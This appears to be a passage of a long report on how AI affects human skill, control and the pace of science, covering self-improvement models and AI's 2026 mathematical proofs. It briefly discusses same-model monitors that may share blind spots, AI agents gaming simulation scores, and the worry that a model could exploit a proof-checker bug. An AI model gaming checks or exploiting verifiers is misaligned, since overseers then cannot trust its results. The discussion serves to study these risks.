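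The two studies may both be right. Budzyń's doctors were still using AI in their other procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so a real effect could fade once doctors work without AI again. The Norwegian trial is also less reassuring than its headline result suggests, because its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

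Randomised experiments on simpler tasks point towards harm, at least in the short run. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three of them with 1,222 people. In the best-controlled one on fractions, some participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar for eleven problems and then lost it without warning. They solved 71% of the last three problems, against 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. Those who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%. (People chose for themselves how to use the AI, so other differences between them may explain part of that gap.)

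This looks more like missed practice than lost skill, since the control group had just worked through eleven similar problems and the other group mostly hadn't. The distinction hardly matters for a student but matters a lot for a fifty-year-old surgeon, and there is still little evidence about cases like the surgeon's.

Dependence may also make the loss harder to measure. In early 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 20%. When it tried to repeat the study with newer tools, the data were unreliable, mainly because more developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI (METR, 2026).

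### Connecting brains to machines

Kurzweil still argues that people should merge with their machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he expects microscopic robots to connect the outer layers of the brain to computers in the cloud during the 2030s. Present implants are much more modest devices that let paralysed people communicate.

Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford set two of the best-known records, first by decoding a man's imagined handwriting and then by decoding a woman's attempts to speak. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reported how fast its first patient could select squares on a screen. The table converts the two text records into bits at about one bit per character, the rate used earlier for the typist, with no deduction for errors.

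| Connection | Reported speed | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined handwriting (2021) | 90 characters a minute | 1.5 |
| Attempted speech (2023) | 62 words a minute, about a quarter of them wrong | 5 |
| Cursor control, Neuralink (2024) | 8 bits per second | 8 |
| Fast typist without an implant | 120 words a minute | 10 |

These results are wonderful for someone who cannot move or speak, but a healthy person would do better with a keyboard. Improved electrodes probably won't change that much, because deliberate thought, according to Zheng and Meister, is limited to about 10 bits per second.

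Kurzweil's merger would have to avoid that ceiling by making the machine part of the thinking, rather than having it exchange messages with the brain. Nobody knows what data rate this needs. One comparison is the corpus callosum, the bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. If each fibre carried only one bit per second, the bundle would carry 200 million bits per second, or 25 million times Neuralink's figure. The number of neurons that scientists can record at once has doubled about every seven years. At that pace, it would take more than 120 years to get from the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's implant to 200 million channels.

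A merger might need far less than this. After surgeons cut the corpus callosum to treat epilepsy, patients still behave like one person in most situations. AI could also greatly speed up the engineering of implants. But an implant would have to both read from the brain and send signals that the brain can learn to use as thoughts, and no patient has anything close to that. Until then, an implant lets people use AI as a tool without using their hands.

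### What people know when a machine has the proof

Mathematics is the clearest case of machines doing the thinking, because AI has now solved several famous open problems. It is also the field where people can be most certain that a result is correct even when they don't understand it.

A proof checker is a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. To trust the result, people need to trust the checker, whose core can be quite small, and confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means. They can often confirm the meaning by reading a page of definitions, even if the proof runs to millions of lines. They then know that the theorem is true, with better grounds than many journal proofs provide, but they may have no idea why it is true.

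Mathematicians faced this question in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map by having a computer work through almost 2,000 cases. The mathematician William Thurston later wrote that the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem and arose because people wanted to understand it. Knowing why something is true often helps with other problems in a way that a long list of checked cases usually doesn't. A 2016 proof about colouring whole numbers filled 200 terabytes, more than anyone could read in many lifetimes.

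Formal proof can also help understanding. Peter Scholze, a leading mathematician, asked for a computer check of one of his own proofs, which he found hard to hold in his head. He said the project, finished in 2022, taught him what made the argument succeed. But people did most of the work, starting from a human-written proof.

AI could write both the proof and the explanation. In an encouraging Google DeepMind experiment, Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted unfamiliar ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and showed examples to four grandmasters, who then did better on new positions that used the same ideas. Four players is a tiny sample, but the test was the right one, because an explanation works if people can then do something new without the machine, whether or not they found it convincing.

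Convincing explanations can do harm. Riedl and Weidmann also analysed data from 1,621 people who received fixed AI advice with explanations and could not question it. Whenever the AI was wrong, people who received its advice did worse than people working alone. In mathematics, a checker can at least confirm the result being explained, but nothing comparable exists for a new drug or an economic policy.

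As a partial substitute, Chen and colleagues had their AI researchers write a short paper describing each method before seeing its results, and a monitor rejected the method if the code did something materially different. This makes it harder for the AI researchers to invent an explanation afterwards. But the monitor was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, the model that did the research, so the two might share blind spots. Tomašev and colleagues still list opacity as a limitation of AI scientists.

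### Who stays in charge

When people use AI as a tool, they keep the last word, but as models improve, overruling them is more likely to make the result worse. If a model is right 95% of the time and a user corrects 30% of its errors, the user must wrongly overrule fewer than 1.6% of its right answers to be as accurate as the model alone. Hospitals and companies that measure results will notice this and discourage overruling, so people will get little practice at judging the model's answers. Having people commit to an answer before they see the model's would keep them in practice, and on the evidence above it may also improve the result. But it takes extra time, and most people who buy AI hope to work faster.

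After a merger, control would depend on who runs the artificial part. Kurzweil expects that part to do most of the thinking eventually, and he still regards the whole as human. But if the artificial part runs on a company's servers, the company could alter someone's judgement with a software update, and the person might not be able to tell. A faster connection would make such changes harder to notice, because a smaller share of what passed through it would get the person's slow, deliberate attention.

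When machines do the thinking, people stay in charge through what they ask for, what they accept and what they can stop. The researcher who spotted the metric stuck at zero could do so because the results still made sense to a human reader. People can go on approving results that no longer make sense to them, and those approvals may even be correct for a long time. If this happens in enough laboratories, companies and ministries, it is one route to gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence without any single takeover.

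## How far could more intelligence speed up science?

More thinking speeds up research only where a shortage of thinking is holding it back. Nearly everyone who forecasts AI's effect on science accepts this. They disagree about how much of research is thinking, how far greater intelligence can work around the rest, and whether AI could improve itself fast enough to change how much science speeds up.

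### Amodei's case for a century in a decade

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. He rejects both the view that superintelligence would transform the world within days and the view that better-than-human thinking would add very little.

His argument starts with supply, the millions of fast copies in his definition of powerful AI. That number is realistic. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that OpenAI alone has enough chips to generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens a day. A model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a research task that takes a person a working day, so those chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers. (The true figure could be ten times lower or higher, and the estimate assumes that expert-level models would cost no more to run than today's.)

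What all these researchers could achieve depends on the marginal returns to intelligence, which fall when something else is scarce. An air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots. Amodei lists five things that could run short in the same way:

- **Speed of the physical world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until the previous one has finished.
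- **Data.** Particle physicists already have more theories than they have measurements to choose between them.
- **Complexity.** In a chaotic system, a huge increase in computing power lets people predict only slightly further ahead.
- **Human institutions.** Laws, habits and governments change slowly, and an AI that respects them has to wait.
- **Physical law.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors.

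Only the last is permanent. He argues that, given time, intelligence could design a better particle accelerator or a cell test that replaces an animal test.

He thinks more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as genome sequencing or the gene-editing method CRISPR. He believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, and he gives four reasons. The same few people make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many could have been made years earlier. They often come from small projects that nobody expected much from. And most don't depend on one another, so researchers can pursue them at the same time. At ten times the usual rate, five to ten years would bring 50 to 100 years of progress.

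He doesn't predict a hundredfold increase, because every round of experiments takes a minimum amount of time and some rounds have to follow others. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical about 100 years in a single year.

Some of these reasons are weaker than they look. Successful scientists attract money and good students, so their repeated success isn't due only to skill. Amodei's main example of a late discovery is CRISPR, which biologists had known about since the 1980s but took another 25 years to use for editing genes. But in 1987 they had found only an unexplained pattern of repeated DNA. They didn't show that it was part of a bacterial immune system until 2007, and they turned it into an editing tool five years later. The example still supports his argument somewhat, because the first clue to CRISPR's function came from matching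 its sequences against known viral DNA, which AI does well.

### Falling research productivity

Economists describe the same problem with a simple equation, which Charles Jones of Stanford (not the Benjamin Jones who studied inventors' ages) uses in his talk *A.I. & Economic Growth* (2025):

growth of ideas = research productivity × research effort.

Research productivity is falling. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) found that computer chips had improved by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, but that keeping up this pace had come to take 18 times as many researchers. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so steady growth has required more and more research.

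If research productivity halves with every 13 years' worth of progress, a century's worth would cut it to about one two-hundredth of today's level. Fitting that century into a decade would also require progress at ten times the normal rate. By the end of the decade, the world would therefore need roughly 2,000 times today's research effort, even if nobody duplicated anyone else's work.

But AI research effort grows very quickly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, estimates that human research effort grows about 4% a year. For AI, the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5 times a year, while the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year. If AI research effort first matched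 human effort and then kept growing at that rate, it would pass the 2,000-fold mark in less than two and a half years.

So falling productivity doesn't by itself prevent the compressed century. But as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom's team measured research effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as people. Increasing effort 2,000-fold would therefore mean 2,000 times the laboratories too, and AI supplies only the thinking. Forethought expects less acceleration where experiments are slow or expensive, as in particle physics and drug development, and more in mathematics and computer science.

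AI might also change which ideas researchers pursue. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) presents an economic model in which firms make discoveries by combining existing ideas, and they choose less distant ideas as AI takes over more of the work. At first, the greater volume of research more than makes up for this. Past a certain level of automation it no longer does, and further AI research slows the growth of knowledge even though it produces more results. This finding comes from a simulation, not data, and models that can read a whole literature may well find more links like Swanson's between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome.

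### The part of research that isn't thinking

Suppose that thinking takes up a share *p* of a project and that AI makes it *s* times faster. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

The same rule limits what many copies can do on a project with sequential steps. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, four of thinking and six of trials. Thinking 100 times faster cuts the four years to about two weeks, but the drug still takes just over six years, so the project runs only 1.66 times as fast. For the same increase in thinking speed to make the project ten times as fast, thinking would have to take up 91% of the original time.

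The formula gives the duration of one project, whereas Amodei's forecast is mostly about how many projects finish. Ten times as many drugs in development could eventually mean ten times as many approvals each year, provided that there were enough patients, doctors and laboratories to test them all. But parallel work can't shorten a chain of discoveries in which each depends on the one before. Biologists had to know the structure of DNA before they could learn to read it, and had to read it before they could sensibly choose which genes to edit. If a century of biology contains 20 such steps, it could fit into a decade if each step needs a minimum of six months of experiments, but would take 40 years if each needs two years. Amodei's forecast depends heavily on there being few such steps, and nobody has counted them.

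Better thinking could also reduce the number of experiments. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated researchers who choose the best available experiment with probability β and otherwise choose at random. If a share *r* of all possible experiments would succeed, the chance of success on each attempt is

β + (1 − β)*r*.

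Raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 makes progress at most about nine times faster. The gain is this large when good ideas are very rare, because *r* is then close to zero. In the simulations, the gain reached 8.9 times when tests were slow and most ideas were useless, but was less than two times when no ideas were useless. Even a perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish when each test took 100 units, compared with 9.4 when each took one.

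These limits follow from Luuk's assumptions. He gave the ordinary researcher a 10% chance of picking the best experiment, and with a 1% chance the ceiling would have been 90 times. He also fixed the length of each test, so his simulated researchers could never invent faster tests, whereas Amodei expects AI to do so.

### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the bottleneck argument to the whole economy. In their model, production consists of many tasks, and each is a "weak link" because no amount of one task can replace another. Total output *Y* depends on the output *Y<sub>i</sub>* of each task through

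*Y* = (Σ *Y<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(σ−1)/σ</sup>)<sup>σ/(σ−1)</sup>,

where σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another and is below 1. If σ is ½, this becomes 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*Y*<sub>2</sub> + …, which is the drug calculation in another form. Take ten equally important tasks. If a machine does one of them infinitely well, output rises by only 11%. With five it doubles, and with nine it is ten times as high. Most of the gain arrives with the last few tasks.

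The history of computing fits this pattern. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones remarks that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving, the private sector would have lost 87% of its later productivity growth.

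They then simulate a future in which AI also automates the production of ideas. If automation continues as it has since 1950, US growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060, but only after machines have taken over the last weak links.

The historical half of this work is hard to check because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research which tasks businesses had automated each year, a method they call "heroic measurement". The bigger problem is using the past to predict the pace of automation, because an AI that does research, unlike a tractor, might work out how to automate the next task. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Jones considers,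 mainly because the blogger expects automation to come sooner. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement to weak links.

Slow economic growth wouldn't rule out fast science either. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would be wonderful even if it barely changed national income.

Inside a laboratory, a weak link could be a slow experiment or a human decision. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that people still have to decide which hypothesis to test. People added most to automated research by setting its direction and noticing when something looked wrong, but there is no obvious reason AI couldn't learn to do that too. Jones also argues that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing the harms forward. Strengthening a chain requires work on nearly every link, but breaking one is enough to do damage.

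### Slow adoption

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even a brilliant invention changes little until people reorganise their work around it. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. Electric power took about 40 years to raise factory productivity noticeably, because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a single steam engine.

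Adoption is even slower where mistakes can kill. One of their examples is a widely sold tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Its developer reported good results, but when researchers checked it in a hospital system, it missed two thirds of the cases. Hospitals have good reason to test such tools slowly, even with a more intelligent model, because doctors still need evidence that it works on their own patients.

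This argument is good when applied to medicine but much weaker when applied to AI research, because an AI company can use a new model on its own computers the day it finishes training, without asking a regulator. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If adoption is slow almost everywhere except AI research, hospitals may still be testing one model when much stronger ones already exist.

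### AI that improves AI

The process Good described, in which AI helps to build better AI, is usually called recursive self-improvement. His argument left open whether the improvements would keep coming quickly. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a feedback loop "supplies no growth law by itself".

Chan and his co-authors, who include academics and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, give a condition for accelerating progress. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Then

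d*A*/d*t* = *A*<sup>1−β</sup>*E*<sup>λ</sup>,

where λ measures how much extra labour helps and β (unrelated to Luuk's) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers, so *E* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>. It rises over time if λ is greater than β, or in other words if *r* = λ/β is greater than 1. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down even though machines do all the work.

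Chan and colleagues quote estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. With the average values, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster after about a year and a half, provided nothing else slows it down.

That number is questionable for several reasons. In two of the three areas, the 90% range for *r* includes values below 1. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress attributed to better software may have come from more chips. A λ of 1.40 is also strange, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output, even though researchers normally duplicate some of each other's work. Keeping the same *r* but setting λ to 1 lengthens the year and a half to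 nearly two years, which is still very fast.

The supply of chips might matter most. Chan and colleagues report that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone looks impossible if research experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody outside the AI companies knows whether experiments have to grow that way.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain acceleration. They measure AI ability on Epoch AI's combined index and find that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since coding agents arrived, each point has raised it by about 9%. So the loop is probably helping but can't yet accelerate without more chips or people, though it seems to be getting stronger. The 15% threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes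 that returns to research are exactly 1. If returns were 1.9, the threshold would fall to about 8%, which AI would already have passed.

They add that the acceleration could be narrow. Models might become extraordinarily good at making software efficient, where a computer can check every result within minutes, without improving nearly as much at biology. The acceleration could also be temporary, if AI quickly improved some parts of model training until the parts it couldn't improve limited further progress.

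The time needed to produce each new generation of AI also limits how fast it can improve. Taken literally, the calculation by Chan and colleagues implies infinitely many doublings in about 19 months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this can happen only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero. Large training runs now take three months or more, which allows at most about four generations a year. Growth at that pace could still be alarming. If each generation were ten times as capable as the last on some measure, four generations would bring a ten-thousandfold increase in a year. Companies can also keep improving a model between large training runs.

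### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad made the most systematic case against an intelligence explosion. He argues that such an extraordinary claim needs very good evidence and that its supporters haven't provided it. His main reasons for doubt are that good ideas get harder to find, that a single bottleneck can stop improvement, and that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

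The newer models already include the first reason as β in the equation, and it slows progress without necessarily stopping acceleration. The third reason depends on the scale used to measure ability. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so a player who gains 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent by ten, and a steady rise in rating means exponential growth in those odds. Self-improvement depends on how much research a better AI model does, and Cunningham and colleagues calculate the strength of the loop without relying on any particular scale of ability.

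The objection about bottlenecks is much harder to answer, because AI companies hold most of the data on chips and experiments that could settle it. Thorstad also seems right about the burden of proof. The recent work makes an explosion plausible enough to prepare for, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

### Whether it matters how far AI goes beyond people

Amodei's critics object that he considers AI only up to genius level. He thinks smarter AI would add little once other things are in short supply. In the drug example, he is clearly right about speed, because once AI has cut the thinking to two weeks, a machine a million times faster could save at most two more weeks.

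But a more intelligent machine might also find a way to halve the six years of trials. The critics have the better argument, and Amodei's account of biology supports them, since he credits most of its progress to tools that made slow or impossible experiments easy. His forecast could be much too low if AI goes far beyond human level and people let it build and use such tools, though they might not. He also writes that the pace he describes is probably near the limit of what society can absorb, which is a reason to go slowly even if AI could go faster.

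### What each forecast assumes

The forecasts are about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. AI software could improve ten times faster while national income grew at 2.5% and hospitals changed slowly. Each forecast depends mainly on one assumption, which future evidence could disprove.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 to 100 years of biology in 5 to 10 (Amodei) | Most major discoveries don't have to wait for one another | AI runs many more projects, but each new tool still has to wait years for the last |
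| A century of technology in a decade (Forethought) | Thinking can make up for a shortage of laboratories and equipment | AI research effort grows a hundredfold, but experimental fields hardly speed up |
| US growth of only 2.5% by 2075 (Jones and Tonetti) | AI takes over tasks at about the pace of earlier machines | Businesses automate in a few years what used to take decades |
| Decades before AI transforms most work (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Institutions can't adapt much faster than they did to electricity | Hospitals and factories reorganise around AI within a few years |
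| AI progress ten times faster within 18 months of full automation (Chan and colleagues) | Returns to research stay well above 1, and chips don't run short | Software progress slows when a company's supply of chips stops growing |

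## What has AI done for science so far?

AI's strongest scientific results so far are in mathematics, and most of the famous ones are less than six months old. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Harvard and Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about which polynomial formulas can be undone by other polynomial formulas (Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* reported that the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, was no closer to a solution, but Alpöge and Claude proved it three months later.

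### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The hypothesis is about prime numbers, which thin out as numbers get larger. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below any number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, then for every *x* above 2,657 the estimate is off by less than

√*x* ln *x* / 8π.

There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and this bound allows an error of at most 1.1 million, or 0.003%. Since Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, mathematicians have proved many other results by assuming it is true, and those results no longer depend on that assumption.

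Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann Hypothesis, which makes the same kind of claim about a family of related functions. There is no paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

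Volunteers checked it within a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof after four checks (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics):

- **The formal statement is the right one.** It was already in Mathlib, where experts had vetted it.
- **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same proof file.
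- **The code proves that statement and not a different one.** Two independent comparison tools found an exact match.
- **The proof is valid.** Lean's own checker accepted it, as did several others that different people had written.

The last check guards against faults in Lean itself. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena Project post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent bug in Lean's core and the worry that an AI model could exploit another. Two of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof have themselves been proved unable to accept a false proof, as long as standard set theory is sound. The volunteers also ran the checkers on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the original could not interfere.

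Alpöge guided much of the work. He worked with Claude for months and chose the older argument that the proof extends, and Claude then developed it in areas he says he has not mastered. The proof is therefore better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what a model can do alone.

### Hundreds of results, mostly from single prompts

OpenAI's release of 6 October is more informative about AI working alone. The company posted 722 manuscripts, which an internal model had written on 372 problems, and withdrew three of them within a day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. Most of the results came from a single prompt.

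Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it made progress on 372 of them, or about 9%. It fully solved 63% of those 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model was not mostly searching for a single object that breaks a rule. The results include 90 problems from a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, although AI models ranked the list.

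Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech and his co-authors value very roughly at $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, the total cost per result was about eleven times higher, or $1,100 to $11,000. The upper figure is only about a month's pay for a mathematician. The cost was already low in August, when OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* put the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000.

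About 45% of the October manuscripts came with some Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, and none of them had any. But a Lean file guarantees only the statement it contains. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds that in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of those papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code did more, so the mismatch is a reason for readers to be careful, not a sign of cheating.

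AI settled two more famous problems in the first days of December. Six papers by an internal OpenAI model disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, and Lean has checked the main result. The papers construct "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly (GeekRadar, 2026, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*). John Milnor found such spheres in seven dimensions in 1956, but nobody had known whether any existed in four.

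An internal Claude model at Anthropic answered the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, its axis stays where it is, so the axis is an invariant subspace of that rotation. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved kind of transformation) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space keeps some smaller closed subspace within itself. Claude constructed an operator that doesn't. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that the paper presenting this result is five pages long. Machine proofs can therefore be short enough for people to study, even if the Riemann proof isn't.

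### How much of this people understand

On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, the mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results by how well people had "digested" them (*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The best digested was a proof, which people can read, that the Euler equations for frictionless fluids can break down in finite time even when the flow starts smoothly. Next was the same result for the Navier-Stokes equations, which include friction. The general strategy of that proof is clear, but someone still has to write it up properly. Tao ranked the Riemann proof as the least digested of the three.

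Tao (2026) warned in September that an AI solution to the Navier-Stokes problem could hold the field back. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so the answer would change little for them. The problem was valuable because people would develop new methods while working on it, and a solution that nobody could learn from might spoil it for that purpose.

OpenAI announced a solution five days later, according to *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026). This earlier result lets an outside force act on the fluid. The approach came from two people, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Scientific American, and the announcement set off an argument over credit. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which finds that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still true, but a student who works through the written proof may be learning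 an argument that no computer has checked.

Cohn argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026) that understanding can't be separated from usefulness, because people who don't understand a subject can't work out what they need to know. This seems too strong for a finished theorem, which anyone can apply without following the proof, but it is more convincing about choosing the next problem. People may also come to understand a proof after AI has produced it. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, and that one mathematician called the implications "staggering".

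### Why mathematics moved first

Mathematicians need no laboratory, and a computer can now check their answers with little effort. Until recently, such a check could take years of human work. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that the usual way of stacking oranges is the densest possible. The referees eventually said they were 99% certain of it. Hales then spent eleven years with more than twenty collaborators on a formal proof. In August 2026, Claude wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists both results as formalised. Anthropic reports that people occasionally commented on priorities during Claude's work but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

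AI also makes human proofs faster to check. On the day of the Riemann announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. According to Torres, several people using different AI models reported problems in it after about eight hours.

Some simple arithmetic shows why cheap checking matters so much. Suppose each attempt costs *g* to generate and *v* to check, and a share *p* of attempts succeed. The average cost of a success is

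(*g* + *v*)/*p*.

If an AI-generated attempt costs $500 and succeeds one time in ten, a $5 check, which might be enough for a formal proof, brings the cost of each success to about $5,000. A $20,000 laboratory test brings it to $205,000. (These prices are only illustrations.) Making the AI free would cut the cost by 99% in mathematics but by only 2% in the laboratory, while doubling the success rate would halve both. So where tests are expensive, AI helps most by proposing fewer bad ideas, and generating more ideas hardly helps.

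When answers can be checked quickly, developers can also train a model by letting it attempt millions of problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. They can't do this if each answer takes a month to check in a laboratory.

### Choosing experiments

AI research lies between mathematics and laboratory science because it needs experiments but can run them on computers. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models choose these experiments well by giving Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended research tasks. The model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so the model's programming skill could not explain the result.

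Jaffe and Sherburn compared Opus 5.5 with the best attempt on each task by any of the 24 experts they recruited, a much harder standard than the average expert. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power, meaning it needed about 43% as much to get equally far. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Expensive laboratories need this ability most, so the result could matter well beyond AI research. But there were only eight tasks, and someone had already decided they were worth doing. The experts may also have had less practice at saving computing power than at getting results.

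### What this implies for the laboratory

AI has had some successes in laboratory science. King led the project behind Adam, a robot that proposed hypotheses about yeast genes, chose and ran experiments to distinguish between them, and then revised the probability it assigned to each. He describes Adam as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge in this way. A later robot, Eve, applied a similar cycle to early drug screening. Tomašev and colleagues mention halicin, an antibiotic compound that a team at MIT identified with AI in 2020. AlphaFold, the best-known case, could learn from decades of measured protein structures, a resource that is unusual in biology.

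In materials science, checking lags behind prediction because software can predict millions of new crystal structures, but chemists still have to make and measure each one. In 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its GNoME system had found 380,000 new crystals likely to be stable, and that other laboratories had independently made 736 of them.

Automating the tests helps only if the machine reads the results correctly. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the products and concluded that none was new, attributing the mistaken claims partly to unreliable automatic analysis of the X-ray data. Today's models may well read such data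 better, but outside chemists took months to find these errors, whereas a proof checker rejects an invalid mathematical proof at once.

Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations, which make checking as easy as it is in mathematics, to filter ideas but not to replace experiments. Most simulations are crude, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that score well in a simulation without achieving what the researchers wanted. Old data can't replace experiments either, since hospital records, for instance, can show that two things go together without showing that one causes the other. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect progress to be very uneven, and faster in fields where computers can check results.

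### More hypotheses and more papers

*AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain conducted for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that nearly half used AI every day. On average, they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would leave time for about a fifth more work.

People are poor judges of how much time AI saves them, though. In METR's early-2025 study, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. The tools have improved a lot since then, so AI probably does save time now, but the true figure could be well above or below seven hours.

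The answers about untested hypotheses are probably more reliable, because scientists can see their own backlog. It had grown for 41% of them and shrunk for about 25%. Codreanu and her co-authors conclude that as some stages of research get easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing. A longer backlog can help, since scientists with more ideas can choose a better one to test, but it also means that some of the time saved goes into producing ideas that nobody has tested.

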